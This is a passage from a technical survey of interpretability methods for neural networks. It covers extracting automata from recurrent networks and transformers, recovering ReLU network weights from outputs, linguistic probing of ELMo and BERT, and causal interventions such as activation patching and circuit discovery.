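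Some networks also cannot be described by a small automaton. After running for 400 seconds on a network trained on simple lists in the JSON data format, the method had produced an automaton with 441 states, although six are enough for the intended language. The automaton agreed with the network on every training string and all the random samples. As Weiss and colleagues point out, L* adds a state only when some input requires it, so the complexity came from what the network had learned. An investigator could use such an automaton to predict the network's answers, but would find it hard to read as an explanation.

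### Automata from transformers

The approximate equivalence query needs internal states to divide, and a transformer has no hidden state that it updates at each symbol. Adriaensen and Maene instead used the activations just before the output step. They argue that a transformer that recognises a regular language must somehow compute, from the whole string at once, the state that an automaton would have reached. Their method extracts Moore machines, which are automata that give each state an output label instead of just "accept" or "reject".

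Researchers trained three one-layer transformers on each of seven regular languages, using strings of 32 symbols. For five of the languages, extraction recovered the exact target machine from all three transformers.

The results for parity (whether the number of 1s is odd or even) show how such an extraction can mislead. On strings of 100 symbols, the transformers made their first mistake after about 17 symbols on average, and over the last ten positions they were right 46 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. Yet two of the three extractions returned the correct parity machine. At those last ten positions, the extracted machines agreed with the transformers' outputs only about half the time. The search for counterexamples begins with short strings, on which the transformers were still correct, and presumably stopped before it reached the lengths at which they failed. The parity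 machine therefore described the transformers well only on short strings.

The method did better when a network had learned a simple rule that happened to be wrong. Adriaensen and Maene trained some transformers only on accepted strings. For the language of strings containing only 1s, these transformers got all of the last ten positions wrong on the test strings, but the extracted machines matched their outputs perfectly. The machines had no "garbage state", the state an automaton enters once a string can no longer be accepted, because training only on accepted strings had not required one.

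In *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024) first approximated the transformer with a model that passes from one state to the next like a recurrent network, and then ran L* on that model. They describe the transformer as a black box, but their method also reads its internal vectors. Adriaensen and Maene object that the resulting automaton corresponds to the states of the intermediate model, and think the extra step is unnecessary.

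### From outputs to weights

A yes-or-no answer provides very little information. Exact numerical outputs provide much more, and under some conditions they determine the weights except for changes that leave every output the same. Some such changes are always possible, such as swapping hidden units. Researchers therefore call a network's weights identifiable if the function it computes determines them up to a stated list of these changes.

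The first theorems concerned units that use smooth, S-shaped functions such as tanh, which turns any number into one between −1 and 1. Since tanh(−x) = −tanh(x), reversing the signs of a unit's bias and of all its incoming and outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged. Grillo and Montúfar review the history of these theorems in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026). In 1992 Héctor Sussmann gave conditions under which the smallest network of this kind for a given function is unique. Charles Fefferman extended the idea to deep tanh networks in 1994. According to *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021), he showed that two such networks that compute the same function have the same architecture and weights, up to reordering units and flipping signs. The result requires a few "generic" conditions, which fail only for exceptional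 weights, such as two that are exactly equal.

In 2021, Verner Vlačić and Helmut Bölcskei traced the harmless changes to identities between shifted and rescaled copies of the activation function, such as tanh(−x) = −tanh(x). These identities generate all the different networks that compute a given function, unless some non-trivial network outputs zero for every input. Such a network could be added to another without changing the outputs.

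The function max(0, x), known as ReLU, replaces negative values with zero. It has more troublesome identities, though the first is mild. The functions 2·max(0, x − 1) and max(0, 2x − 2) are the same. Both are 0 up to x = 1, and both are 4 at x = 3. In the first network, the unit has an incoming weight of 1, a bias of −1 and an outgoing weight of 2. In the second, these are 2, −2 and 1. No query can distinguish the two networks, but they differ only by a rescaling, and the unit switches on at x = 1 in both.

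The other identity hides more. For any number t,

max(0, x − t) − max(0, t − x) + t = x.

The network ReLU(x − t) − ReLU(t − x) + t outputs x for any value of t. If x is at least t, the first term is x − t and the second is 0, so adding t gives x. If x is less than t, the first term is 0 and the second subtracts t − x, so adding t again gives x. At x = 3, for example, t = 0 gives 3 − 0 + 0 and t = 5 gives 0 − 2 + 5. Both units switch at t, but the kinks in their outputs cancel, so no number of queries can recover t. The network's behaviour therefore gives no support for explaining one of these units as a detector for "x is greater than 5".

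Requiring the smallest machine removes such ambiguity for automata, but not here. A network with a single hidden unit cannot output x for every x, so two units are already the minimum.

### Finding where the units switch on

Despite these ambiguities, *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (Rolnick and Körding, 2019) showed that an investigator can often recover a ReLU network from its outputs. The output of such a network is piecewise linear. Along any straight line through input space, it changes at a constant rate except at kinks, where a unit switches on or off. The method finds these kinks by comparing the rates of change at neighbouring points and narrowing the search where they differ.

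Kinks from a unit in the first layer lie on a flat surface. For instance, a unit that computes max(0, x + 2y − 4) switches on along the line x + 2y = 4. An investigator who finds kinks at (4, 0) and (0, 2) can draw the line through them and calculate that the two weights and the bias are in the ratio 1 : 2 : −4. The overall scale remains unknown but, as before, rescaling is harmless. The line also doesn't determine which side the unit is active on, so the method finds that sign in a later step.

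The boundary of a unit in a later layer bends wherever it crosses the boundary of an earlier one. Suppose two first-layer units compute max(0, x) and max(0, y), and a second-layer unit switches on when max(0, y) − 3·max(0, x) exceeds 1. Its boundary is the horizontal line y = 1 where x is negative and the line y = 1 + 3x where x is positive. The boundary bends at x = 0 because the unit for x starts to contribute there, and the new slope of 3 is the size of the second-layer unit's weight on the unit for x, relative to its weight on the unit for y. The bend also shows which unit comes first. By following the boundaries from crossing to crossing, the investigator can work out the network one layer at a time, including the number of units in each layer.

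Rolnick and Körding proved that this works for all but a vanishingly small set of networks in which the output changes slope at every boundary and the boundaries of every two connected units cross. They tested the method on small networks, some with random weights and others trained to recognise handwritten digits or to memorise 1,000 random points. It recovered the first layer very accurately in networks with two or more hidden layers. It also recovered the second layer in networks with two, though it sometimes missed a small fraction of that layer's weights.

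Some of these gaps are unavoidable. If two connected units are never on at the same time, a small change to the weight between them has no effect on any output. This can happen even when the weights are chosen at random.

The word "most" in the title of Grillo and Montúfar's paper refers to architectures. They proved that every ReLU architecture with at least two inputs and at least two units in each hidden layer has some identifiable weights, and that these fill a region with positive volume. They did not prove that most settings of the weights are identifiable, and they also constructed a region where no unit is superfluous but the weights can still vary without changing the function. Whether the outputs determine a particular trained network therefore has to be established for that network.

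Grillo and Montúfar also point out that Rolnick and Körding's argument guarantees uniqueness only among networks that meet its geometric conditions, and that it leaves the signs open in the last hidden layer. Because max(0, −u) = max(0, u) − u, reversing a unit's direction adds only a straight-line term, and several such terms can cancel. Grillo and Montúfar's theorem rules out this cancellation for generic weights. It also implies that, in these architectures, the number of independent quantities that behaviour can reveal is the number of weights and biases minus the number of hidden units, because each hidden unit can be rescaled without changing the network's behaviour. For example, a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output has nine weights and biases, and its behaviour can reveal seven independent combinations of them.

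### Recovering weights by imitation

Rolnick and Körding's method depends on kinks, so it does not work for smooth activation functions. In *Expand-and-Cluster*, Martinelli, Şimşek and colleagues (2023) trained new networks, called students, to copy the target network's outputs.

Training a student of the same size as the target and reading off its weights usually fails because training gets stuck. For one target with four inputs and four hidden units, none of 20 students of the same size learned to copy it exactly. Students with at least twice as many hidden units did much better, but they had surplus units. For example, a student might copy a target unit that has an outgoing weight of 3 using two units with the same incoming weights and outgoing weights of 1 and 2. It might also contain groups of units that cancel out. The researchers therefore trained many large students and grouped similar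 units across them. Units that correspond to the target recur across students, whereas surplus units vary. The researchers kept one unit from each large group to reconstruct the target, then fine-tuned the result.

Martinelli and colleagues recovered 118 of 150 artificial targets that they had designed to be difficult. Of the 118 recovered networks, 111 had exactly the right number of units, and the other seven had at most four too many. They also tried networks with one hidden layer that they had trained on three standard image collections. The table gives some of the results. The error is the average cosine distance between a unit's true and recovered incoming weights, which is 0 when they point in the same direction.

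| Training images | Activation function | True hidden units | Recovered size ÷ true size | Average cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | sigmoid | 256 | 1.08 | 0.00038 |
| MNIST (digits) | ReLU | 64 | 1.12 | 0.00046 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | softplus | 64 | 1.28 | 0.0015 |
| CIFAR10 (objects and animals) | softplus | 64 | 1.06 | 0.014 |
| CIFAR10 (objects and animals) | ReLU | 64 | 1.92 | 0.0024 |

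Ten of their 15 reconstructed image networks were within 10 per cent of the right size. The worst, a ReLU network, was nearly twice the size of its target, although the units that matched the target were accurate. The reconstruction of a deeper network, with three hidden layers of 30 units each, had four extra units in the last hidden layer. Pictures of clothing were enough to reconstruct a network trained on digits, so the queries did not have to resemble the target's training data. But these networks are tiny by current standards, and the researchers say the main obstacle to reconstructing larger ones is the resources needed to train students accurately enough.

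### What an outsider would need

These theorems and experiments assume more than an outsider usually has. The weights must be generic or meet conditions that nobody can check in advance. The investigator also needs to know what kind of network it is, such as a fully connected ReLU network, even if the method then finds the number of units. Adding noise to the outputs makes Rolnick and Körding's method fail, and Martinelli and colleagues need the network's probabilities or the scores behind them, not just the most likely label.

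The theorems also compare functions over a whole region of inputs, usually all of them. For tanh networks, any small region is enough in principle, because the values of such a smooth function on one region determine its values everywhere. This is not generally true of ReLU networks. A unit that computes max(0, x − 1,000,000) outputs zero whenever x is below a million, so tests in that range would miss it, just as they could miss the automaton's secret string. *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of their Identifiability* (2021) therefore treats recovery from finitely many inputs as a separate question.

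Grillo and Montúfar cite 2025 work by Tran and colleagues that has begun to classify the changes to a transformer's weights that leave its function the same. Attention alone allows many such changes. To set how much one token draws on another, a transformer multiplies one token's vector by a set of "query" weights and the other's by a set of "key" weights, then multiplies the two results. In the simplest case, with one weight of each kind, a query weight of 2 and a key weight of 3 have the same effect as weights of 1 and 6. With full matrices, the investigator can recover at most the product of the two, which leaves far more freedom in the weights than the rescaling of single units in a ReLU network.

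Even a complete recovery would give the outsider only what anyone who downloads a model with public weights already has. L* produces a small automaton that a person can read, at least when the language is simple. Rolnick and Körding's method produces a list of numbers, and the investigator would still have to work out which intermediate results those numbers compute, just as the people who trained the network would. With the list, however, the investigator can record and change the network's activations, which is impossible with the outputs alone.

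## The representational view: reading linguistic structure with probes

BERT-large, a transformer that Google released in 2018, represents each word in each layer as a list of 1,024 numbers, called activations. None of these numbers is labelled "noun" or "subject", so researchers who take the representational view use probes to find out what linguistic information such lists contain.

### Building a probe

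To build a probe, researchers first choose a property and a collection of text that people have already labelled for it. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, chose part of speech and the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text in which each word has one of 45 tags, such as "singular noun". They ran the sentences through ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018, and saved each word's activations with its tag. ELMo's weights stayed fixed throughout.

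The next step is to train a small model, called a probe, to predict the tag from the activations. The simplest is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the word's activations, plus a bias, for each tag and predicts the tag with the highest total. With 1,024 activations and 45 tags, the probe has 46,080 weights and 45 biases. Hewitt and Liang trained theirs on about 40,000 sentences and tested it on others. Given the activations from ELMo's first layer, it predicted 97.2 per cent of the tags correctly.

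That number means little without a baseline. Most English words nearly always have the same tag, so a probe that only recognised each word would do well. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, trained a somewhat larger probe on the vectors ELMo gives words before it uses any context, and the probe reached 93.7 per cent. The same kind of probe reached 97.5 per cent on the first layer that uses context, so context added less than four points.

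### The structural probe

A tag describes a single word, but syntax also connects words to one another. In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) looked for whole dependency trees, in which every word except the main one is attached to the word it depends on. The distance between two words is the number of links separating them in the tree. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a companion article, gives the example "The chef who went to the store was out of food". "Chef" is at distance 1 from "was", while "store" is at distance 4 from "was" even though the two words are adjacent in the sentence. The distances between all pairs of words determine the tree, because words at distance 1 are directly linked.

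The structural probe tests whether a network's activations reproduce these distances. It consists of a single matrix B. If hᵢ and hⱼ are the activations for words i and j, the predicted distance between the words is

‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖².

In other words, one subtracts one list of activations from the other, multiplies the result by B, squares each entry and adds up the squares. For a sentence of n words with tree distances d(i, j), the training error is

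(1/n²) Σᵢⱼ | d(i, j) − ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² |.

Training looks for the B that minimizes the sum of these errors over all the training sentences. The same B has to work for every sentence.

Hewitt and Manning squared the distances because it worked better in practice, and geometry may explain why. Suppose three words all depend on a fourth. Each is at distance 1 from the fourth word and 2 from the other two. With ordinary distances, the fourth word would have to lie exactly halfway between every pair of the others, which is impossible. Squared distances avoid this problem because each link in a tree can have length 1 and a direction perpendicular to all the others. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance between two words then equals the number of links between them.

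The researchers turn the predicted distances into a tree by computing the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. The score is the share of the correct tree's links that also appear in the minimum spanning tree.

In the sentence "The dog chased a cat", the correct links are the–dog, dog–chased, chased–cat and a–cat. The table gives the true distances, followed in brackets by predicted distances invented for this example.

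| | dog | chased | a | cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **the** | 1 (1.2) | 2 (2.2) | 4 (3.3) | 3 (3.6) |
| **dog** | | 1 (1.0) | 3 (2.1) | 2 (2.4) |
| **chased** | | | 2 (1.1) | 1 (1.4) |
| **a** | | | | 1 (0.9) |

We start with the closest pair and keep adding the next closest, skipping any link that would close a loop. This gives a–cat (0.9), dog–chased (1.0), chased–a (1.1) and the–dog (1.2), which connect all five words. The correct link chased–cat (1.4) is left out because chased and cat are already connected through "a". Three of the four correct links are in the tree, so the score is 75 per cent.

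Hewitt and Manning's original results, on Penn Treebank test sentences, were as follows.

| Source of the tree | Correct links (%) |
|---|---|
| ELMo's word vectors, without context | 26.8 |
| Each word simply linked to the next | 48.9 |
| Average of the sentence's word vectors, weighted towards nearby words | 51.7 |
| Recurrent layer with random weights, on top of the word vectors | 59.8 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 |
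| BERT-base (a smaller BERT), layer 7 | 79.8 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 |

ELMo and BERT had learned only from plain text, whereas the probe had been trained on trees. B could reduce the activations to 64 or 128 dimensions without making the reconstructed trees less accurate, so representing the trees needed few dimensions.

Because the predicted distances do not show which of two linked words depends on the other, Hewitt and Manning trained a second matrix, B, so that ‖Bhᵢ‖² matched a word's depth in the tree, with the main word at depth zero. On layer 16 of BERT-large, this matrix identified the main word in 90.1 per cent of sentences, compared with 64.4 per cent for the random recurrent layer.

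Hewitt and Manning wrote that a deep neural network would almost certainly make a more accurate probe, but they wanted to test the strict hypothesis that a single linear transformation turns distances between activations into distances in the tree. The 82.5 per cent therefore measures how well that hypothesis fits BERT-large, and a different kind of probe might recover more of the tree.

### What the probe could have learned by itself

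A probe learns from thousands of labelled examples, so a high score may reflect what the probe has learned about tagging rather than anything the network computed. Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to measure how much a probe can learn on its own. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "cat" might always count as a past-tense verb, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these tags. Since the network cannot have encoded the random tags, the probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

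| Probe on ELMo, layer 1 | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Adding a layer of 1,000 units improved accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and by 21.6 points on the random ones. The larger probe could therefore have memorised most of the real tags, though this does not prove that it did. A probe with 10 hidden units was almost as accurate and much more selective. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was then the most popular way to restrain a probe, but it did not help with part of speech.

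Predicting which word each word depends on was harder. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units got 92.3 per cent right. It got 93.0 per cent right on a control task in which each word followed an arbitrary rule such as "always attach to the last word", so its selectivity was negative.

Networks with random weights are another common control, and probes do surprisingly well on them. Hewitt and Liang trained linear part-of-speech probes on ELMo's second layer and on a random recurrent layer that received ELMo's trained word vectors. The probes were 96.6 per cent accurate on ELMo's layer and 96.3 per cent on the random one. A random layer still mixes each word's vector with those of its neighbours, and a probe can learn to use both, so the small gap doesn't show that training taught the second layer almost nothing about parts of speech.

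The selectivities were further apart, at 31.4 for ELMo and 20.6 for the random layer. Hewitt and Liang inferred that the probe on ELMo relied less on recognising individual words and more on something ELMo had learned. This inference is plausible but indirect, since the control task measures how easily a probe can memorise words, not what the probe relied on for the real tags. They also cite 2018 work by Kelly Zhang and Samuel Bowman, who found that trained networks clearly outperformed untrained ones when the probe had fewer training examples.

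*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) extends Hewitt and Liang's control tasks to probes that predict numbers instead of categories.

### Counting the effort as well as the accuracy

Hewitt and Liang chose the size of a probe by hand, and Zhang and Bowman chose the amount of training data. Voita and Titov replaced both choices with a single measure, description length. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the tags, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. If both have a probe that gives the correct tag a probability of p, sending that tag takes −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit when p is 1/2 and 3 bits when p is 1/8. Without a probe, sending one of 45 equally likely tags takes about 5.5 bits.

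Bob does not have Alice's probe, so the message length must also account for the probe. In the variational code, Alice sends the probe's weights along with the tags, and training removes units that would lengthen the message more than they shorten it. In the online code, she sends the first 0.1 per cent of the tags without using a probe. Alice and Bob then train identical probes on those tags, use the probes to compress the next batch, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until Bob has all the tags. This message is short if the probe learns from few examples.

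Each cell in the table shows the result for real tags, then for random tags. The probes began with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each.

| ELMo activations | Accuracy (%) | Variational code (kilobits) | Online code (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors, without context | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| Layer 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |

On the word vectors, the probe predicted random tags more accurately than real ones, but the real tags had a much shorter code. After training with the variational code, the probe for the real tags needed 33 and 49 units in its two hidden layers, compared with 214 and 137 for the random tags. Voita and Titov repeated this comparison with ten probe designs. The real tags had a shorter code in all ten, even though the probe predicted the random tags more accurately in eight.

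They also compared ELMo with a copy that had random weights above the word vectors. The first trained layer gave a shorter code than the random one on all seven linguistic tasks. For labelling the relation between two linked words, such as subject or object, the variational code took 158 kilobits with the word vectors, 103 with the random layer and 80 with the trained layer. Mixing the word vectors with random weights shortened the code by 55 kilobits, and training those weights shortened it by another 23. Someone who compared the trained layer only with the word vectors would attribute the full 78-kilobit reduction to training.

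### Sentences without meaning

None of these controls separates syntax from meaning. A probe could predict how "chef", "cooked" and "meal" are connected from what the words mean. In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) therefore trained probes on ordinary English and tested them on sentences like those in Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky", made by replacing many words with invented ones that looked English and had the same grammatical form. The correct trees stayed the same, so a probe that relied only on syntax should have done equally well.

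Every probe did worse. For one type of probe, trained to get the whole tree right rather than each distance, the share of correct links fell by an average of 15.4 points across BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, three transformers from 2018 and 2019. The probe on BERT still scored 20.4 points higher than the same probe on vectors that encoded only the word and its position.

The structural probe lost more of its advantage. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell scored it by the correlation between predicted and true distances, and compared it with a baseline that ignores the words and returns the most typical tree for a sentence of that length. BERT's lead over this baseline shrank from 0.078 to 0.037. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 scored by a baseline that links each word to the next.

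Hall Maudslay and Cotterell concluded that earlier probing results cannot count as evidence about syntax alone, since the probes had also used meaning. They did not conclude that the networks lack syntax. The probes had been trained on sentences in which meaning was a useful clue, and a probe trained on nonsense might have found structure that these missed.

They also pointed out that these trees are much simpler than the ones linguists draw. Five words can form only 125 trees if the links have no direction or label, and some of those trees are far more common than others. With directions and 36 possible labels, there are more than a billion.

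### The objection from information theory

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, objected to the idea of measuring how much syntax a network's activations contain. They argued that "how much" should mean mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the activations reduces uncertainty about the tag. If T is the tag and R the activations,

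I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R),

where H(T) is the uncertainty before anyone sees the activations and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. In their English data, H(T) was 3.61 bits. Their best probe on a multilingual version of BERT left 0.23 bits of uncertainty, so they estimated that the activations supplied at least 3.38 bits.

The estimate is a lower bound because an imperfect probe leaves more uncertainty than necessary. The most accurate probe therefore gives the best estimate, whatever the probe's size, and restricting a probe to make it selective only makes the estimate worse. Pimentel and colleagues also saw no reason to penalise memorisation, which is part of knowing a language.

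Their main theorem is that BERT's activations contain exactly as much information about the syntactic tags as the original sentence does, provided that no two sentences produce the same activations. Processing cannot add information, so the activations contain no more than the sentence does. They also contain no less, because one could in principle work backwards from them to the sentence. The assumption that activations differ is mild, because two long lists of real numbers are extremely unlikely to match exactly. It is just as plausible for a network with random weights, so by this measure training adds nothing. A perfect probe would therefore measure a property of English rather than of BERT.

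The same paper's experiments show how much the imperfections of real probes matter. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT in eleven languages with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. In theory BERT cannot do worse, because its activations also determine which word it is. Yet in six of the eleven languages, the probe on BERT left more uncertainty about part of speech than the probe on fastText did. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to limited training data, which kept the probe from learning to extract information that was present in BERT's activations.

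BERT did better than fastText in all eleven languages at labelling the relation between two linked words. The largest gain was in English, at 0.55 bits, or 12 per cent of the initial 4.48 bits of uncertainty. Pimentel and colleagues consider this small, but fastText had left only 1.00 bit of uncertainty and BERT reduced that to 0.45, so context removed more than half of what remained.

### Why ease of extraction matters

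The usual reply accepts the theorem but holds that probes measure how easily information can be extracted rather than how much there is. The black-or-star problem from the section on the formal view shows the difference. The two inputs fully determine whether exactly one of "black" and "star" is true, but no single unit can compute the answer from them. Suppose the network also has two hidden units that compute max(0, black − star) and max(0, star − black). Their sum is 1 when exactly one is true and 0 otherwise, so a linear probe on the hidden units succeeds. Yet the hidden units contain less information than the inputs, because both are 0 for a black star and also for something that is neither black nor a star.

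Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) made this idea precise in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* by defining information relative to the functions an observer can compute. Computation can create usable information for such an observer, although it cannot create mutual information. *Conditional probing* (2021) connects the definition to probes. Two sets of activations that determine each other are equally useful if the probe may be any function, as in Pimentel and colleagues' theorem, but one can be far more useful than the other if the probe has to be linear.

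The same paper applies this to the problem of word identity. The researcher trains one probe on a baseline, such as the context-free word vectors, and another on both the baseline and the activations. The difference between their scores shows how much the activations add for a probe of that kind.

Pimentel and colleagues did not reject this reply. They wrote that a better representation should make its information easier for a probe to learn, and called for a rigorous definition of ease of extraction. The two sides therefore disagree less about the mathematics than about whether a probe should be as powerful as possible or deliberately limited.

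A drawback of limiting a probe is that the result then depends on which limit the researcher chose. One argument for linear probes is that the next layer of a network also begins by multiplying activations by weights, so it can easily extract whatever a linear probe can. But a later layer might combine the activations in ways that a linear probe cannot, and there is no theorem showing that one class of probe is the right one.

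### What a well-controlled probe establishes

A well-controlled probe shows that a property can be decoded from a particular layer, with one class of probe, on one kind of text. Changing any of these can change the result. Hewitt and Manning's scores varied between layers of the same network, Hewitt and Liang's depended on the size of the probe, and Hall Maudslay and Cotterell's fell when the words were replaced with nonsense.

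According to *Excess Separability* (2026), the consensus is that a failed probe is only weak evidence that a property is absent. The property may still be present in another layer, or in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, checked 147 studies that used probes to look for syntax in transformers, and 85 per cent of them reported finding it. Studies that compared layers most often got their best results in the middle ones. Graichen and colleagues warn that journals and conferences may favour positive findings, and more than half of the results in their wider review of 337 articles come from BERT and its variants. Still, so many successes would be hard to explain if these networks' activations held no readable syntax. Probes alone cannot show whether the networks use that syntax when they predict words.

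## The causal view: changing the inside and watching the output

A probe can find information that a network never uses. Suppose a network adds three numbers, x, y and z, by passing each one straight to the output. It also has a spare unit that computes x + y, but the weight from that unit to the output is zero. A probe on the spare unit would predict x + y perfectly, yet changing the unit's activation would not change the output. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) use a simple network with the same property to argue that probes cannot measure how activations affect the output.

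Researchers who take the causal view intervene on activations instead of only reading them. Interventions are still uncommon in research on syntax. Graichen and colleagues found them in only 19 per cent of the work they reviewed.

### Ablation and patching

The simplest intervention is ablation, which sets a component's activation to zero or to its average. Suppose a network that adds x, y and z uses a unit that holds x + y. On the input (1, 2, 3), setting that unit to zero changes the answer from 6 to 3. This shows that the unit matters, but not what it represents, because zeroing a unit that held z would also reduce the answer by 3. The component may also never be zero in normal use, so the rest of the network may respond oddly.

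Activation patching replaces a component's activation with one the same component produced for another input. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives an example. A researcher runs a language model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves one component's activation, then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" with the saved activation in place of the component's own. If the model now outputs "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component helps it recall where landmarks are.

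Researchers also call this an interchange intervention, or a swap. The source is the input that supplies the activation, and the base is the input that receives it. A swap that leaves the output unchanged is weaker evidence than one that changes it, because a component that matters may seem unimportant. Makelov and colleagues cite a 2023 finding that normally inactive components can compensate when an intervention disables another component.

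### Testing an algorithm

Patching shows that a component matters, but testing an algorithm requires predicting the exact output. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a network that adds three digits, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that the network first computes s = x + y, stores s at some location, and then adds z.

For the base input (1, 2, 3), the network gives 6. For the source input (4, 5, 6), the algorithm gives s the value 9. If we set s to 9 and leave z at 3, the algorithm predicts 9 + 3 = 12. To test whether the network does the same, we run it on the source, save the activations at the proposed location, and run it on the base with those activations swapped in. If the network gives 12, it passes the test for this pair.

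However, this pair cannot distinguish x + y from the other partial sums. Each digit in the source is three higher than its counterpart in the base, so replacing any two digits gives 12. The source (4, 0, 7) is more informative. The table shows the output we would expect after a swap from this source into the base (1, 2, 3).

| What the location holds | Source (4, 5, 6) | Source (4, 0, 7) |
|---|---|---|
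| x + y | 12 | 7 |
| y + z | 12 | 8 |
| x + z | 12 | 13 |
| x alone | 9 | 9 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 11 |
| nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |

The 1,000 possible inputs give a million ordered pairs of base and source. If the network matches the algorithm on all of them, and also passes the corresponding test for the location that holds z, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. This means that changing a variable in the algorithm and changing the corresponding part of the network have matching effects.

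Real networks rarely match the algorithm perfectly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. If 870 of 1,000 swaps do so, the IIA is 87 per cent. This figure does not show whether another algorithm would score as well.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give a general definition. Let L be the network, H the algorithm and i an intervention on the network. One map, ω, turns i into an intervention on the algorithm, and another, τ, turns the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables. The definition requires that, for every i that ω covers,

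τ(Run(L after i)) = Run(H after ω(i)).

Intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same values as translating the intervention and then running the algorithm. One example uses a circuit with four binary inputs, which checks whether the first two match, whether the last two match, and whether those two answers agree. In a network that implements it, a pair of hidden units represents the answer to the first check, which is "yes" when their activations are equal. A layer of four other units corresponds to nothing in the circuit. An abstraction can group units together and ignore others, provided the interventions still match. According to *Causal Abstraction* (2023), mediation analysis, an older method that measures how much of an input's effect passes through a given component, is a special case of causal abstraction.

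Networks that learn to add may not follow any of the neat algorithms in the table. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) describes a test of the three partial sums on a GPT model that adds three numbers. All three partial sums had intermediate IIA from layer 5 to layer 11, which suggests that the model does not move through the sum in discrete steps.

In the first large test on language, models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The sentences combined words such as "every", "no" and "not", as in "every baker eats no bread". A BERT-based model got 88 per cent of the test examples right, and a recurrent network 46 per cent. Geiger and colleagues hypothesised that a successful network would compare matching phrases, such as the two sentences' objects, and combine the results up the sentence's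 tree. Swaps showed that the BERT model partly followed this procedure and the recurrent network did not.

### Finding a circuit

Circuit discovery starts from a behaviour, so researchers can use it when they have no algorithm to test. They choose pairs of inputs that differ in one respect, patch each component in turn, and keep the components that have a large effect on the output, which together form the circuit. In a transformer, the components are usually attention heads (the parallel parts of each attention layer) and feedforward layers (the ordinary layers of units that come after attention). To check that the circuit is sufficient, researchers can replace all activations outside it with values from other inputs. If the behaviour persists, the circuit is enough to produce it on the inputs they tried, though only a proof could extend this to all inputs.

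In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) compare this work to the earlier extraction of finite automata from recurrent networks. But an automaton describes what the whole network does, while a circuit identifies the parts responsible for one behaviour.

### Subject–verb agreement in many languages

In *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024) looked for the circuit that makes verbs agree with their subjects in Gemma 2B, a Google model with about two billion weights. They used pairs of sentences that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural, with other words between the subject and the verb. They patched activations from one sentence into the other and measured how much this changed the difference between the model's scores for the two verb forms, such as "has" and "have".

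In the early layers, patching the position of the subject noun had a large effect. In layer 13, attention carried the information to the last position, where the model predicts the verb. One attention head in that layer had the largest effect of any. A single unit in the same layer's feedforward part, number 2069, then did much of the work of choosing the verb. When its activation was positive, it raised the scores of plural forms such as "are" and "were", and when it was negative, it raised those of "is", "has" and "was". (Gemma's design allows negative activations.)

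The same head and unit were important in Spanish. The head's output varied mainly along one direction, with singular subjects at one end and plural subjects at the other. Ferrando and Costa-jussà found this direction using English sentences, then added it to the head's output on Spanish ones. The model switched from singular to plural verbs, and subtracting the direction had the reverse effect. Its other top predictions hardly changed, so the intervention had not simply disrupted the model.

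Gemma 7B and Gemma 2 2B each had a head with a similar role, although in Gemma 2 2B the English direction completely reversed the Spanish prediction only for plural subjects. The evidence that the head carries grammatical number is strong because patching and adding the direction gave consistent results. But the researchers used a validation set to choose how far to push the activations, so the reversals do not show how large the signal is in normal use.

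The earlier work used closely related languages and models from one company. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues, 2026) extended it to 29 languages and six models from five families. In 24 of the languages, the verb changed with its subject in the contrasts tested. In four it did not, and English was in between because only the third person singular differs ("she speaks"). The prompts had the form "Conjugation of the verb … in present tense", followed by a pronoun and the start of the verb, so the model had to supply the ending.

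Gidi and colleagues patched each attention head's output from a prompt with one pronoun into a prompt with another. They measured how much of the original preference this restored:

recovery = (Δ_patched − Δ_base) / (Δ_source − Δ_base),

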